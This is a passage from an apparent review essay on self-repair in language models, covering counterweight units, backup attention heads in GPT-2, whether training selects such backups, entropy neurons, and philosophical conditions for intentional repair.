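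To measure a later unit's contribution at a given dose, the researchers hold the core at that dose and record the margin. They then replace the unit's activation with its value on the twin statement, taken with the core at the mirror-image dose, and record the margin again. The fall in the margin is the unit's contribution, $E$, which is positive if the unit supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. The core has the same dose in both measurements, so the damage to the core cancels out.

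The proposed law is that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The term "own" is what the unit contributes when the core's signal is gone, and $\gamma$ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

### Why a straight line matters

We can compare an invented counterweight (own = 1, $\gamma$ = −3) with a unit that switches on only after the core has lost most of its signal. The second unit stays at −2 until the dose falls below 0.25, then jumps to 1.

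| Dose | State of the core's signal | Counterweight | Threshold unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −2 | −2 |
| +0.5 | Halved | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0 | Removed | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | Half reversed | 2.5 | 1 |
| −1 | Fully reversed | 4 | 1 |

Comparing only the intact network with a dose of 0 would show the same rise, from −2 to 1, in both units. At the half dose, however, the counterweight has already moved halfway, while the threshold unit hasn't moved. The counterweight's response is a straight line, so there is no point at which it switches on. Its slope of −3 also applies in the intact network, where it accounts for the unit's opposition.

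At a dose of −1 the core favours the wrong answer, so a unit that works against the core favours the right one. The contribution of 4 at the bottom of the table is not a rescue, because the unit is doing what it did at a dose of +1, with the sign of its input reversed.

One neuron in layer 27 of the Qwen model, for example, has a fitted line with an own term of about −1.8 and a slope of −1.16. On true statements it contributed −2.86 in the intact model and −0.50 with the core fully reversed. Its opposition shrank by more than 2 logits, but it still opposed the right answer throughout that range. Ahmad and colleagues feature one such neuron from each model, and all four have negative own terms. When the core's signal is removed, each one "compensates" only by lowering the margin less than it did in the intact model.

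### How well the law fits

The researchers chose the units to test from the weights alone, before measuring any doses. They looked for neurons and parts of attention heads whose output raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "false" and "fake". The core could affect 81 of these. They fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and found reliable slopes in 68 units, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

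Ahmad and colleagues describe the 68 units as following the law, but their test checked only whether the slope differed from zero, not whether the response was linear. For four of the 68, the simplest version of the line explains only 7% to 11% of the variance. For the median unit, the version with separate own terms for true and false statements explains 82% to 91%, depending on the model.

The researchers ran the better test of straightness after fixing the lines, using new doses of +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained from 65% of the variance (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama). This is good evidence against a sharp switch like the one in the table, but weaker evidence for a straight line, because the new doses lie between the old ones and any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had less than a sixth of the line's squared error. The responses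 bend slightly, so a gradual switch could still fit some of them.

Beyond a dose of −1, most responses flatten out, and only ten of the 68 units continue along the same line. This limits how well the law applies to older experiments, since zero ablation can fall well outside the range where the law holds.

The weights provide a partly separate check. If the slope reflects fixed wiring, it should be steeper for units whose input weights align with the vector the core adds to the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 between alignment and steepness in the four models, which supports the idea that the coupling exists before any intervention. But alignment predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, and it doesn't predict the slope's sign.

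In models with two core neurons, a threshold unit might respond only when both are lost, so the joint effect would exceed the sum of the separate ones. The joint effect did exceed the sum in Mistral at the lower doses, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to the signal that one core neuron still carries when they alter only the other. In Gemma, fully reversing both core neurons raised the contributions of the opposing units by 0.43 on average, compared with 0.34 and 0.13 for each one alone. That is slightly less than the sum and gives no sign of a threshold.

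Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether normalisation could produce their results. In one neuron from each of three models, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. Normalisation also can't turn opposition into support, because it divides by a positive number. Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30% is compatible with this result because it is a share of a different quantity after a different intervention. Deleting a head tends to shorten the residual stream, but swapping in the value from a twin statement doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result doesn't carry over to deletion, and they recommend freezing the divisor when deleting components.

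The main limitation is that most of the evidence comes from one true/false task, measured at a single token. The researchers also picked units whose effect on truth words was easy to read, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the network.

### Counterweights or dormant backups

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the Mary-and-John task, where earlier researchers had identified the heads involved. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and made 300 pairs of sentences by swapping the two names. Ten of the known heads come late enough for the core to affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes.

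| Head | Usual description | Slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Copy suppression | −0.886 | Follows the law |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Follows the law |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Follows the law |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Follows the law |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Follows the law |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Follows the law |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Follows the law |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No reliable slope |
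| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No reliable slope |
| 11.10 | Copy suppression | −0.035 | Curved response |

Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, which fits the independent finding that it suppresses whatever the name movers predict. Head 11.10's response became a straight line once the researchers treated 10.7 as part of the core, so the earlier curve probably came from 10.7. None of the heads that the core can't reach had a reliable slope.

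The word "counterweight" fits the other six heads less well. Head 10.0 is a name mover and raises the logit of the right name in the intact model. The backups, according to McDougall and colleagues, have no large negative effect there. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens. For example, a unit with own = 3 and a slope of −3 contributes 3 when the signal is gone and 6 when it is reversed, but it contributes nothing in the intact network, so it was not opposing the right answer before the damage. Some units in the true/false task also have negative slopes without opposing the right answer. One in Mistral has an own term of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it supports the right answer by about 0.22 in the intact model.

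This resolves part of the disagreement with Gong and colleagues, who call the backups dormant. "Dormant" describes how little a head contributes in the intact network, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe how its contribution changes with the core's signal. A head can contribute very little and still be coupled to the name movers, as we would expect from the attention patterns that McDougall and colleagues found.

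The two flat heads are harder to reconcile with the law. Head 10.6 tripled its contribution when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in it. Gong and colleagues set the outputs of three name movers to zero, while Ahmad and colleagues altered two by swapping in values from a twin sentence. Head 10.6 might respond only to the loss of the third name mover, or only to a more extreme disturbance. Either way, the law doesn't yet explain this backup.

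A single experiment could test both descriptions. A researcher would scale the output of all three name movers together, in small steps from zero to perhaps one and a half times normal strength, with the normalising divisor frozen, and measure each backup's contribution at every step. If the backups are coupled to the name movers as the law describes, their contributions should rise steadily as soon as the signal drops below normal strength, and fall below their normal level when it is stronger. If they respond only to a loss, their contributions should stay flat at normal strength and above, then rise once the signal drops past some point.

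The steps above normal strength matter because Ahmad and colleagues tested only doses of +1 and below. The closest evidence is from Rushing and Nanda, who added a head's own output back into its input in GPT-2 Medium. The head's direct effect fell in proportion to how much they added, as expected under steady coupling, but this was one head responding to itself. Backups might not show the same pattern. If the name movers already hold a backup's attention to the right name close to zero, strengthening them can't push it much lower. The backup's response would then stay flat as the name movers were strengthened above normal and rise as they were weakened below it, and "dormant" would describe that head better.

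## Function: whether training put a component there for what it does

Experiments on a trained network can show that one head takes over when another is missing, but not whether training put it there for that purpose. A car carries a spare tyre because tyres fail, whereas a coat left on the back seat may keep the driver warm if the heater breaks, though nobody put it there for that reason. Calling the head a "backup" suggests that it is like the spare tyre, which is a claim about training and requires some account of how training could have produced a spare.

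### Two meanings of "function"

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins defines a part's function as what it contributes to whichever capacity of the whole system we want to explain. Pumping is a function of the heart because it helps to explain how the body circulates blood. This kind of function, called a causal-role function, doesn't depend on history, so a heart that formed by chance this morning would have it too.

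Cummins's definition of function doesn't distinguish what a part is for from what it happens to be good for. If the capacity is naming the right person after a researcher has removed the name movers, the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small have the function of supplying the name, and the joint removals are good evidence that they do. But normalisation also restores part of a lost logit, so by this definition it has a function in repair.

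Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) defines function historically. A part has the function of doing something if it is there because it does that thing, and if the thing results from its being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound that doctors find useful, but the sound isn't their function because it isn't why we have hearts. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) explain the "because" in terms of selection. On their account, the heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that led to more hearts.

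Language models don't reproduce, so a definition of function that requires reproduction would give their parts no functions. Justin Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017) also allows functions for parts that persist without being copied. If a brain keeps some synapses and loses others because of what they do, the surviving ones have functions, even if no gene specified them. Garson adds that the parts must belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting, because otherwise the hard rocks on a beach would have functions just for outlasting the soft ones.

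### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Gradient descent fits Wright's definition fairly well. Suppose an attention head happens to attend slightly to the right name early in training. Strengthening this tendency would lower the loss, so the next update strengthens it. After many such updates the head copies names reliably, because weaker versions of the same behaviour lowered the loss.

Training also involves something like competition between components. If one head already gets the name right, little error remains, so the other heads receive only a small gradient from that sentence. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can then leave some components almost unused. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes this in a 30-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. With one choice of optimiser, roughly a quarter of the MLP units ended up nearly unused.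 Matching each unit's decay to the size of its gradient reduced the number of such units by 95%, so the balance between decay and gradient largely determined which units stayed in use. With AdamW, a different version of the optimiser, fewer than 1% of units were nearly unused and the loss was lower, so this effect may be uncommon in practice.

The case against is that gradient descent calculates which small change would reduce the loss and applies it to the only network there is. It never produces competing variants, so there is nothing to select between.

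Some parts of a network also persist without any known advantage over the parts that fade. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied entries of the residual stream that grow to hundreds or thousands of times the usual size at one position in the text. Three training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with different random seeds had none of their three largest entries in common. In the run they followed most closely, the entries that finished largest were already ahead after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps, while other large entries later collapsed. The researchers couldn't find what separated the two groups, because the forces that training exerted on them overlapped. This resembles retention within a population, but luck may have determined which entries survived.

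We can assess the claim that backups are there to repair damage without deciding whether gradient descent is selection in Garson's strict sense. Even on Wright's looser definition, the claim requires that repairing damage made a difference during training. Apart from weight decay, gradient descent responds only to the loss, so the repair would have to have lowered the loss on some training text.

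### By-products

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists against assuming that selection produced every feature that looks useful. Their example is the basilica of San Marco in Venice, where a dome rests on arches. A dome built this way leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches, whether or not anyone wants to decorate them. Mosaics fill the spaces at San Marco so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold them.

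The repair that comes from normalisation is a by-product in this sense. Engineers include the division by $\sigma$ because it makes training more stable, and the same division causes the amplification that follows a removal.

McGrath and colleagues use a distinction from biology to consider the same possibility for the Hydra effect. Niko Tinbergen's *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963) separates four questions about a behaviour: what mechanism causes it, what it is good for, how it develops in the individual and how it evolved. The Hydra effect protects a network against a kind of damage that never occurs in normal use, so it seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest it might be useful during training even though it is useless afterwards.

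Tinbergen's last two questions, about development and evolution, largely merge for a network. An animal develops within one lifetime and its species evolves over many, but gradient descent both builds the network and does whatever selection there is. Interpretability researchers therefore have an advantage over biologists, because they can inspect the history that a selected function depends on if someone saved checkpoints (copies of the weights at different stages of training).

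### An argument against selected backups

There is a simple argument that training can't have produced a true spare:

1. Training never removes components, so every head runs on every training text.
2. The loss affects a component's weights only if a small change in them would alter the loss on some training text.
3. While the main component works, small changes to a fully dormant backup don't alter the loss.
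4. So training can't have shaped or kept a fully dormant component as a backup.

The perfect backup in Gong and colleagues' proof, whose gradient is zero while the primary heads are in place, illustrates the third premise.

Training would do nothing to maintain a fully dormant spare component, and weight decay would slowly shrink its weights towards zero because no gradient would oppose it. With the settings that McClendon and colleagues used for their smallest model, a weight that never received a gradient would shrink to about 27% of its starting size over 40,000 steps.

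The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise may not be true of the heads that researchers call backups, because these heads may do useful work on other inputs. Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copying names in more general text, where these heads can affect the loss and receive a gradient. However, this supports only the claim that training selected them for copying names. Their usefulness when the name movers are removed could still be a by-product.

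A backup head might also have been active earlier in training, perhaps as the main name mover until another head replaced it. Philosophers disagree about whether a leftover part keeps its old function. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) ties function to recent selection, which implies that the head would have lost its old function. Even if the head kept that function, training would have selected it as a main component, not as a spare.

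The most serious objection is that real backups aren't fully dormant. The eight heads contribute 0.57 logits on the Mary-and-John sentences while the name movers are intact, so they receive a gradient even there. The name movers presumably also work better on some sentences than others, and on an awkward one they might attend to the wrong word. A later head that contributed more whenever the name was still missing would lower the loss on those sentences, and gradient descent could strengthen that response without anyone removing a component.

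In that case, training would have selected the head because it compensates for weak name movers, and ablation would be an extreme version of a weakening that happens in ordinary text. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' finding that several backups respond to graded changes in the name movers' signal, but it still needs direct evidence. A researcher could sort ordinary sentences by how much the name movers contribute, then check whether the backups contribute more when the name movers are weak and whether that extra contribution lowers the loss.

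### What dropout would favour

The first premise is false for any model trained with dropout, because dropout removes components at random. According to McGrath and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup heads they had found.

Consider a network with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose sum should be 1. The loss is the squared difference between the output and 1. At each step, training keeps each weight with probability $q$ and otherwise replaces it with zero, independently of the other. The expected loss is

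$$\left(1 - q(w_1+w_2)\right)^2 + q(1-q)\left(w_1^2+w_2^2\right).$$

The first term measures how far the average output is from 1, and the second is the variance that the random removals cause. Without dropout, $q$ is 1 and the second term is zero, so the loss is the same for every pair of weights that sums to 1 and does not push training towards 0.5 and 0.5 over 1 and 0.

The choice matters at $q = 0.5$, where the best equal split is 2/3 each and the best arrangement with a single weight is 1 and 0. The last column of the table adds a unit, not included in the formula, that contributes 1 only if the first weight is missing.

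| Parts kept (probability 1/4 each) | Squared error, equal split | Squared error, single weight | Squared error, conditional backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 1/9 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected loss** | **1/3** | **1/2** | **1/4** |

Sharing is better than relying on one weight, so dropout favours spreading a job across components. But sharing isn't self-repair, because if one of the two shared weights is removed, the other still contributes only 2/3. The conditional backup does compensate, and it performs better than sharing. It is also more complex, because the second unit has to come later in the network and read the first one's output. So if training removes components at random, gradient descent can favour a true spare.

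Finding that a network shares a job doesn't show that dropout, or any need for robustness, was the cause. If we write $v_1 = qw_1$ and $v_2 = qw_2$ for the average contributions, the expected loss becomes

$$(1 - v_1 - v_2)^2 + \frac{1-q}{q}\left(v_1^2+v_2^2\right),$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a weight-decay penalty. Weight decay also prefers two weights of 0.5 to weights of 1 and 0, since the squares sum to 0.5 instead of 1. It would produce the same sharing in a network that never lost a component.

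Real networks needn't behave like this example. McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest entries in Pythia's residual stream accounted for 55% of the squared length at that position at step 16,000 and 99% at the end. The job became more concentrated even though training used weight decay throughout. At step 16,000, the three entries were partly redundant. Removing any one of them reduced attention to that position by at most 0.015, whereas removing all three reduced it by 0.08.

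Removing components during training doesn't always favour spares, either. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained small models with learned switches that kept only the most relevant neurons and heads for each text. The loss counted the model's predictions both with and without these removals. An automated search for the connections involved in tasks like the Mary-and-John one kept 79 in an ordinary model and 30 in the best self-ablating ones. Ferrao and colleagues contrast their method with dropout, which forces redundancy because its removals are random.

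The smaller count is consistent with a more specialised network, but the search works by removing connections, so it may have missed alternatives. Ferrao and colleagues didn't measure self-repair, so we can't tell whether the self-ablating models had fewer backups. These models also predicted text somewhat less well. In one of the two with 30 connections, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts new text) rose from 5.73 to 6.58.

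### Repair without dropout

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. They say this disproves Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but dropout might still have strengthened the backups in other models.

McGrath and colleagues propose an explanation called natural dropout. If gradient descent occasionally broke a component by accident, networks that could tolerate the loss would do better during training. They stress that this is a conjecture. The breakages would have to be fairly frequent and sudden to be a good substitute for real dropout, but the collapses that McClendon and colleagues saw were gradual. When a component fades over thousands of steps, training can adjust the other weights along the way, so the network doesn't need a spare ready in advance.

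Rushing and Nanda instead prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer updates the prediction in the residual stream to reduce its remaining error. Something early in the network adds a signal that causes later heads to copy a name. The first head able to copy the name does so, and its output also cancels the signal, so later heads with the same ability contribute less. If a researcher removes the first head, the signal is not cancelled and a later head copies the name.

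This account doesn't require any component to fail during training, so it is easier to reconcile with the argument above. Whether the repair is a by-product depends on what training selected the later heads for. If they were selected to copy the name whenever the stream doesn't yet contain it, the repair is not a by-product, because an ablation creates that same condition. If they were selected for something narrower, such as copying names in a particular kind of sentence, the repair is accidental. Rushing and Nanda describe self-repair as a side effect that the hypothesis predicts.

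Their evidence includes heads that they call self-repressing. When they added three times the output of one such head in GPT-2 Medium to its own input, its direct effect fell. A head never receives its own output in normal operation, so training can't have selected this exact response. But earlier heads may produce similar output, and the same mechanism may make the head contribute less when they do. Part of the fall could also come from normalisation at the head's input, which scales down the rest of the input when a large vector is added.

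The hypothesis probably doesn't apply to the whole network. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that contribute more when they read their own output, and report anecdotal evidence that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to be self-repaired. Some tasks also depend on a sequence of different heads, and a later layer can't easily redo such a task from the beginning.

### Entropy neurons

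Some neurons have an effect through normalisation that seems useful in itself. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines entropy neurons in the last layer of several models. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

In GPT-2 small, the final matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. About 12 directions among the 768 have almost no effect on any logit, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output barely changes the logits directly, but it lengthens the residual stream, so $\sigma$ grows and every logit shrinks. If the two most likely tokens have logits of 10 and 8, a 25% increase in $\sigma$ reduces these to 8 and 6.4. The first token is then about five times as likely as the second, instead of about seven times.

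To test this mechanism, the researchers removed the neurons' variation while holding $\sigma$ at its normal value. About 80% of the neurons' effect on the loss disappeared in GPT-2 small, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2. Only 30–40% disappeared in the Pythia and Gemma models, so the neurons there also affect the loss in other ways.

One neuron in GPT-2 small, number 2378 in the last layer, seems to act as a hedge against confident errors. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model had predicted correctly and rose sharply on some where it had given a wrong token high probability. The neuron is especially active in repeated text, where models give the next token very high probability. Capping it reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70% in passages that the researchers had duplicated, but by at most 20% in naturally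 occurring repetitions.

The neuron's activity depends on induction heads. When the researchers made the most important induction head attend only to the start of the text, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to 4. When they instead gave the head its average output for repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a sign that the text is repeating, whatever the words are.

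This gives the neuron a clear causal role. Stolfo and colleagues argue that it is also important, because entropy neurons have unusually large output weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training would be unlikely to keep these neurons unless they did something valuable.

However, weights can stay large even if they barely reduce the loss. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a tiny gradient that keeps pointing the same way can still produce a substantial update. McClendon and colleagues measured the force that keeps the weights behind massive activations from shrinking. Computed from the raw gradients, it was about 0.0001, far below Pythia's weight decay rate of 0.01, but after AdamW's division it exceeded that rate. The same could be true of entropy neurons, in which case their large weights would show only that training pushed steadily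 in one direction, not how much the neurons reduce the loss.

We also can't tell from the size of the weights which effect training was responding to. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons changes whether a model answers from its context or from what it learned in training, and that this happens more often than when random sets of neurons are ablated. That could be a second function or a consequence of altered confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined other directions that have little direct effect on the logits. Some changed the entropy a great deal, apparently through normalisation, while others hardly changed it. So a component that writes to these directions doesn't necessarily have the function of regulating confidence.

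The directions themselves may be a by-product of how the model was trained. Stolfo and colleagues write that the existence of these directions suggests "the model deliberately limits its representational power". But an appendix to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* compares two versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, identical except that one was trained with dropout. The version with dropout had a more pronounced set of directions with little effect on the logits. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the training method can enlarge this unused space, which neurons may then use. Similarly, the spaces that held Gould and Lewontin's mosaics were a by-product that artists then used.

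It is more plausible that training selected entropy neurons for what they do than that it selected dormant backups for what they do. Entropy neurons affect the loss on repeated passages and confident mistakes, both of which occur in ordinary training text, so gradient descent could act on that effect. It is still uncertain whether the neurons help on balance. The paper's main comparison averages the size of the change in loss and ignores its direction, so it shows that the neurons affect the loss but not that they improve the model's predictions.

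### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also recover from damaged text. Training can favour this ability directly, because ordinary text contains typing errors and missing words, and a model that predicts well despite them has a lower loss. Training is therefore more likely to have selected for recovery from damaged text than for recovery from the removal of an attention head.

But recovery can appear without that pressure. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained two small attention-only transformers on error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted between 10% and 90% of the numbers in new sequences. The larger model still gave the right next number half the time when about 40% of the sequence was corrupt. Training can't have selected for this ability, because the model had never seen an error. It probably succeeded because the sequences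 are redundant. A few correct numbers are often enough to work out the rule, so a model that combines evidence from many positions can tolerate some corrupt ones.

Garg and Beck then trained the model further on moderately corrupted sequences. The level of corruption at which the model was right half the time rose from 40% to 90%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean sequences. The first 40% was a by-product of learning the task, and training for robustness produced the rest. Someone who tested only the final model couldn't have distinguished the by-product from the effect of robustness training.

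Garg and Beck treat handling misspellings as a problem related to self-repair but distinct from it. Their experiment changes only the text and leaves every component working as usual, so a model that handles misspellings well might have no backups.

### How to test for a selected function

The experiment on corrupted numbers suggests how to test the claim about backups. Researchers would train models that differ only in whether components fail during training, then measure self-repair in each. The two versions of Pythia, with and without dropout, would be a convenient start. If the version with dropout showed more self-repair, the next step would be to train a third model with stronger weight decay and no dropout, since dropout and weight decay can both spread a computation across components.

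Training checkpoints could help separate the other explanations, and Pythia includes about 150 for each model. If a backup is a leftover main component, its contribution should be large at first and shrink as another head takes over. If training shaped it to compensate for weak name movers, it should become sensitive to them after they develop, and the model's loss should decrease on sentences where they perform badly.

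Researchers could also test whether the backup's sensitivity to the name movers helps or hurts the model on ordinary text. For example, they could leave the name movers intact but prevent the backup from responding to changes in their output. If the loss didn't rise on any kind of text, this would count against the idea that training maintains the response because it is useful.

The most direct test would be to damage a backup and resume training. McClendon and colleagues ran this kind of test on massive activations in their 51-million-parameter model. They set the weights that produce the largest entry to zero, trained for another 200 to 300 steps and found that the entry grew back. When they made it too large late in training, it shrank. The response depended on overall size and not on the particular entry. When they enlarged the top 16 entries together by a comparable amount, training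 removed 71% of the excess, compared with 73% for the largest entry alone.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on backups by deleting one backup's weights, leaving the name movers intact and resuming training. For the same kind of control, they would repeat the procedure on an unrelated head of similar size. If the backup recovered its ability to copy names but not its sensitivity to the name movers, that would be a reason to think that training maintains the copying and that the repair is a by-product.

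## Intention: what deliberate use would require

Even if training kept an attention head because it repairs damage, it wouldn't follow that the network intends to repair anything. Evolution kept blood clotting because it stops bleeding, but blood has no intentions. Selection explains how a part came to be there. To intend a repair, the network would need a present state that represents the repair as a goal and guides the choice of means to it.

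### Intention and intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" more broadly than "intention", to mean that a state is about something. A belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather, but someone can hold it without intending to do anything. An intention to take an umbrella is also about something, and it guides what the person does next.

Interpretability researchers often find states that seem to be about something. The name movers' output carries the name "Mary", and some neurons respond to French text. Philosophers disagree about how much more than correlation this kind of representation requires. Even on a generous view, these findings show at most that the network has states with intentionality (states that are about something), not that it is trying to do anything with its heads or neurons.

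### Four conditions from the philosophy of action

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) identifies intentional actions by the question "Why?". In one example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives the purpose of the action before it. His arm also casts a moving shadow on some rocks, but that isn't why he moves it.

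Donald Davidson argues in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person's reasons for an action must also cause it. His *Freedom to Act* (1973) describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally, so a goal has to guide the behaviour as well as trigger it.

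Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) looks at what people do once they have an intention. It compares two pilots who expect their bombs to kill children in a school. One is aiming at the weapons factory next door, while the other wants to kill the children to terrorise the population. If the children were evacuated, only the second pilot would have to change his plan. People track the outcomes they intend and adjust their behaviour to reach them, but they don't do this for side effects.

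We can draw four conditions from these accounts:

1. Goal: an internal state represents an outcome, and changing that state changes which outcome the system works towards.
2. Link: an internal state represents that a particular means leads to that outcome.
3. Choice: the system has more than one means available, and its goal and link states determine which one it uses.
4. Adjustment: if that means fails, the system turns to another because it hasn't reached the goal.

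Researchers can test all four by intervening on a network. The best test of a link is to make it false. Someone who wrongly believes a switch controls the heating will press it when the room is cold. Similarly, if a network had a state recording which head can supply a name, and a researcher edited that state to point to a useless head, the network should then use that head.

The claim that the network uses spare neurons in order to keep its answer right is a claim about means, so it needs the link and choice conditions. Without those two conditions, a thermostat would come close to qualifying, and "intentionally" would mean very little. It is fair to object that the conditions are too strict for much of everyday action. Anscombe didn't think of an intention as an inner state that comes before an action, and a practised typist hits the right keys intentionally without thinking about which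 finger goes where.

The opposite objection is that no list of functional conditions could be enough. John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. People outside think the room contains a Chinese speaker, but the person inside doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle concludes that running the right program is not enough for understanding, and the same argument would apply to intention. Critics reply that the person and the rulebook together might understand Chinese even if the person alone doesn't.

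Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but we can still use the four conditions to identify poor candidates for intention. A network that fails them lacks the organisation that intentional use of a spare part involves, although if Searle is right, a network that meets all four might still have no intentions.

### Training, the model and its parts

The intention could belong to the training process, the whole model or a single component. The loss function gives training something like a goal, but nothing in gradient descent represents spare heads as a means of lowering the loss. Engineers who add dropout to make a network robust may well intend it to have spares, but that intention is theirs, not the network's.

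Taken literally, the phrase "jump into action" describes backup heads as agents. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker criticise similar language about brains in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They argue that only a whole person or animal can decide or believe something, so it is a mistake to say that a brain does. We judge that people have decided something from what they say and do, and a region of the brain doesn't behave in these ways. The argument applies even more clearly to an attention head, which only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and combines the results.

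Daniel Dennett defends this way of talking as a temporary measure. In *Brainstorms* (1978) he suggests dividing a capable system into simpler sub-agents, then dividing those again until each does something a basic machine could do. The explanation is circular only if a sub-agent keeps the whole ability we set out to explain. He defends it similarly in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), a reply to Bennett and Hacker.

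The purposeful-sounding phrase "it suppresses copied words", said of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, is mostly harmless because McDougall and colleagues replaced it with an account of where the head attends and which vector it adds. "The backup notices that the name mover has gone" is less harmless because researchers so far only partly understand what raises the backups' attention to the name, and "notices" stands in for the missing part of the explanation.

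We also can't assume that a system which intends an action intends what its parts do to carry it out. Someone who intends to climb the stairs uses thousands of muscle fibres, and when some tire, the body recruits others. The climber doesn't intend to use spare fibres and may not know that they exist. So even if a model intended to say "Mary", this wouldn't show that it used spare heads intentionally. For that, its goal, or its representation of how to achieve the goal, would have to concern the heads themselves.

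### The conditions applied to four systems

A thermostat has a goal in a minimal sense, because its setting represents a temperature and changing the setting changes what the heating does. But it controls only one boiler, and if that boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps sending the same signal.

The immune system is much more flexible. The body produces B cells with randomly varied receptors, and those that bind to an invading virus multiply. If the virus mutates, different cells multiply, and if one defence is missing, others can often control the infection. This gives the immune system something like choice and adjustment, but as far as we know, no state in it represents ending the infection as a goal. Each cell responds to local chemical signals. A system can therefore compensate for losses in sophisticated ways without intending to.

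For a network with redundant neurons, the evidence comes mostly from the Mary-and-John task. McDougall and colleagues found that the part of the residual stream that encodes the predicted name, the obvious candidate for a goal state, has little effect on self-repair. Nobody has found a state that represents which heads can supply a name. The network also doesn't choose which heads to use, because every head runs on every input and the network adds up their outputs.

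The case for adjustment is better, because the remaining heads do contribute more after one is removed. But if the network were correcting its answer towards a goal, we would expect the correction to match the shortfall, and the repair that Rushing and Nanda measured was sometimes too large. The part of the repair that comes from normalisation also favours whichever token is leading, even if that token is wrong.

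We can imagine a network that would meet all four conditions. One state records that the sentence needs a name, and another records which later heads can supply one. A monitoring component checks whether the name mover has produced its usual output. If it hasn't, the monitor activates one of the recorded heads, then another if that one fails too. If a researcher changed the first state to record that no name was needed, losing the name mover would no longer cause the monitor to activate another head.

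| System | Goal | Link | Choice | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | In a thin sense | No | No | No |
| Immune system | No | No | Only by selection among cells | Yes, but not towards a represented goal |
| Network with redundant neurons | None found | None found | No | Partial, with no sign of a target |
| Imagined network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Detecting a loss and rerouting around it wouldn't be enough for deliberate use. A hospital's emergency power supply detects a power cut and switches to a generator, but it doesn't represent why the hospital needs electricity or that the generator can provide it. Real transformers could in principle contain something like the imagined network, since later layers can use the output of earlier ones, but the redundancy experiments haven't found one.

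### Planning a rhyme

Better evidence for goals and means comes from how models write rhyming couplets. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers asked whether the model selected "rabbit" before starting the second line or only at the end of it.

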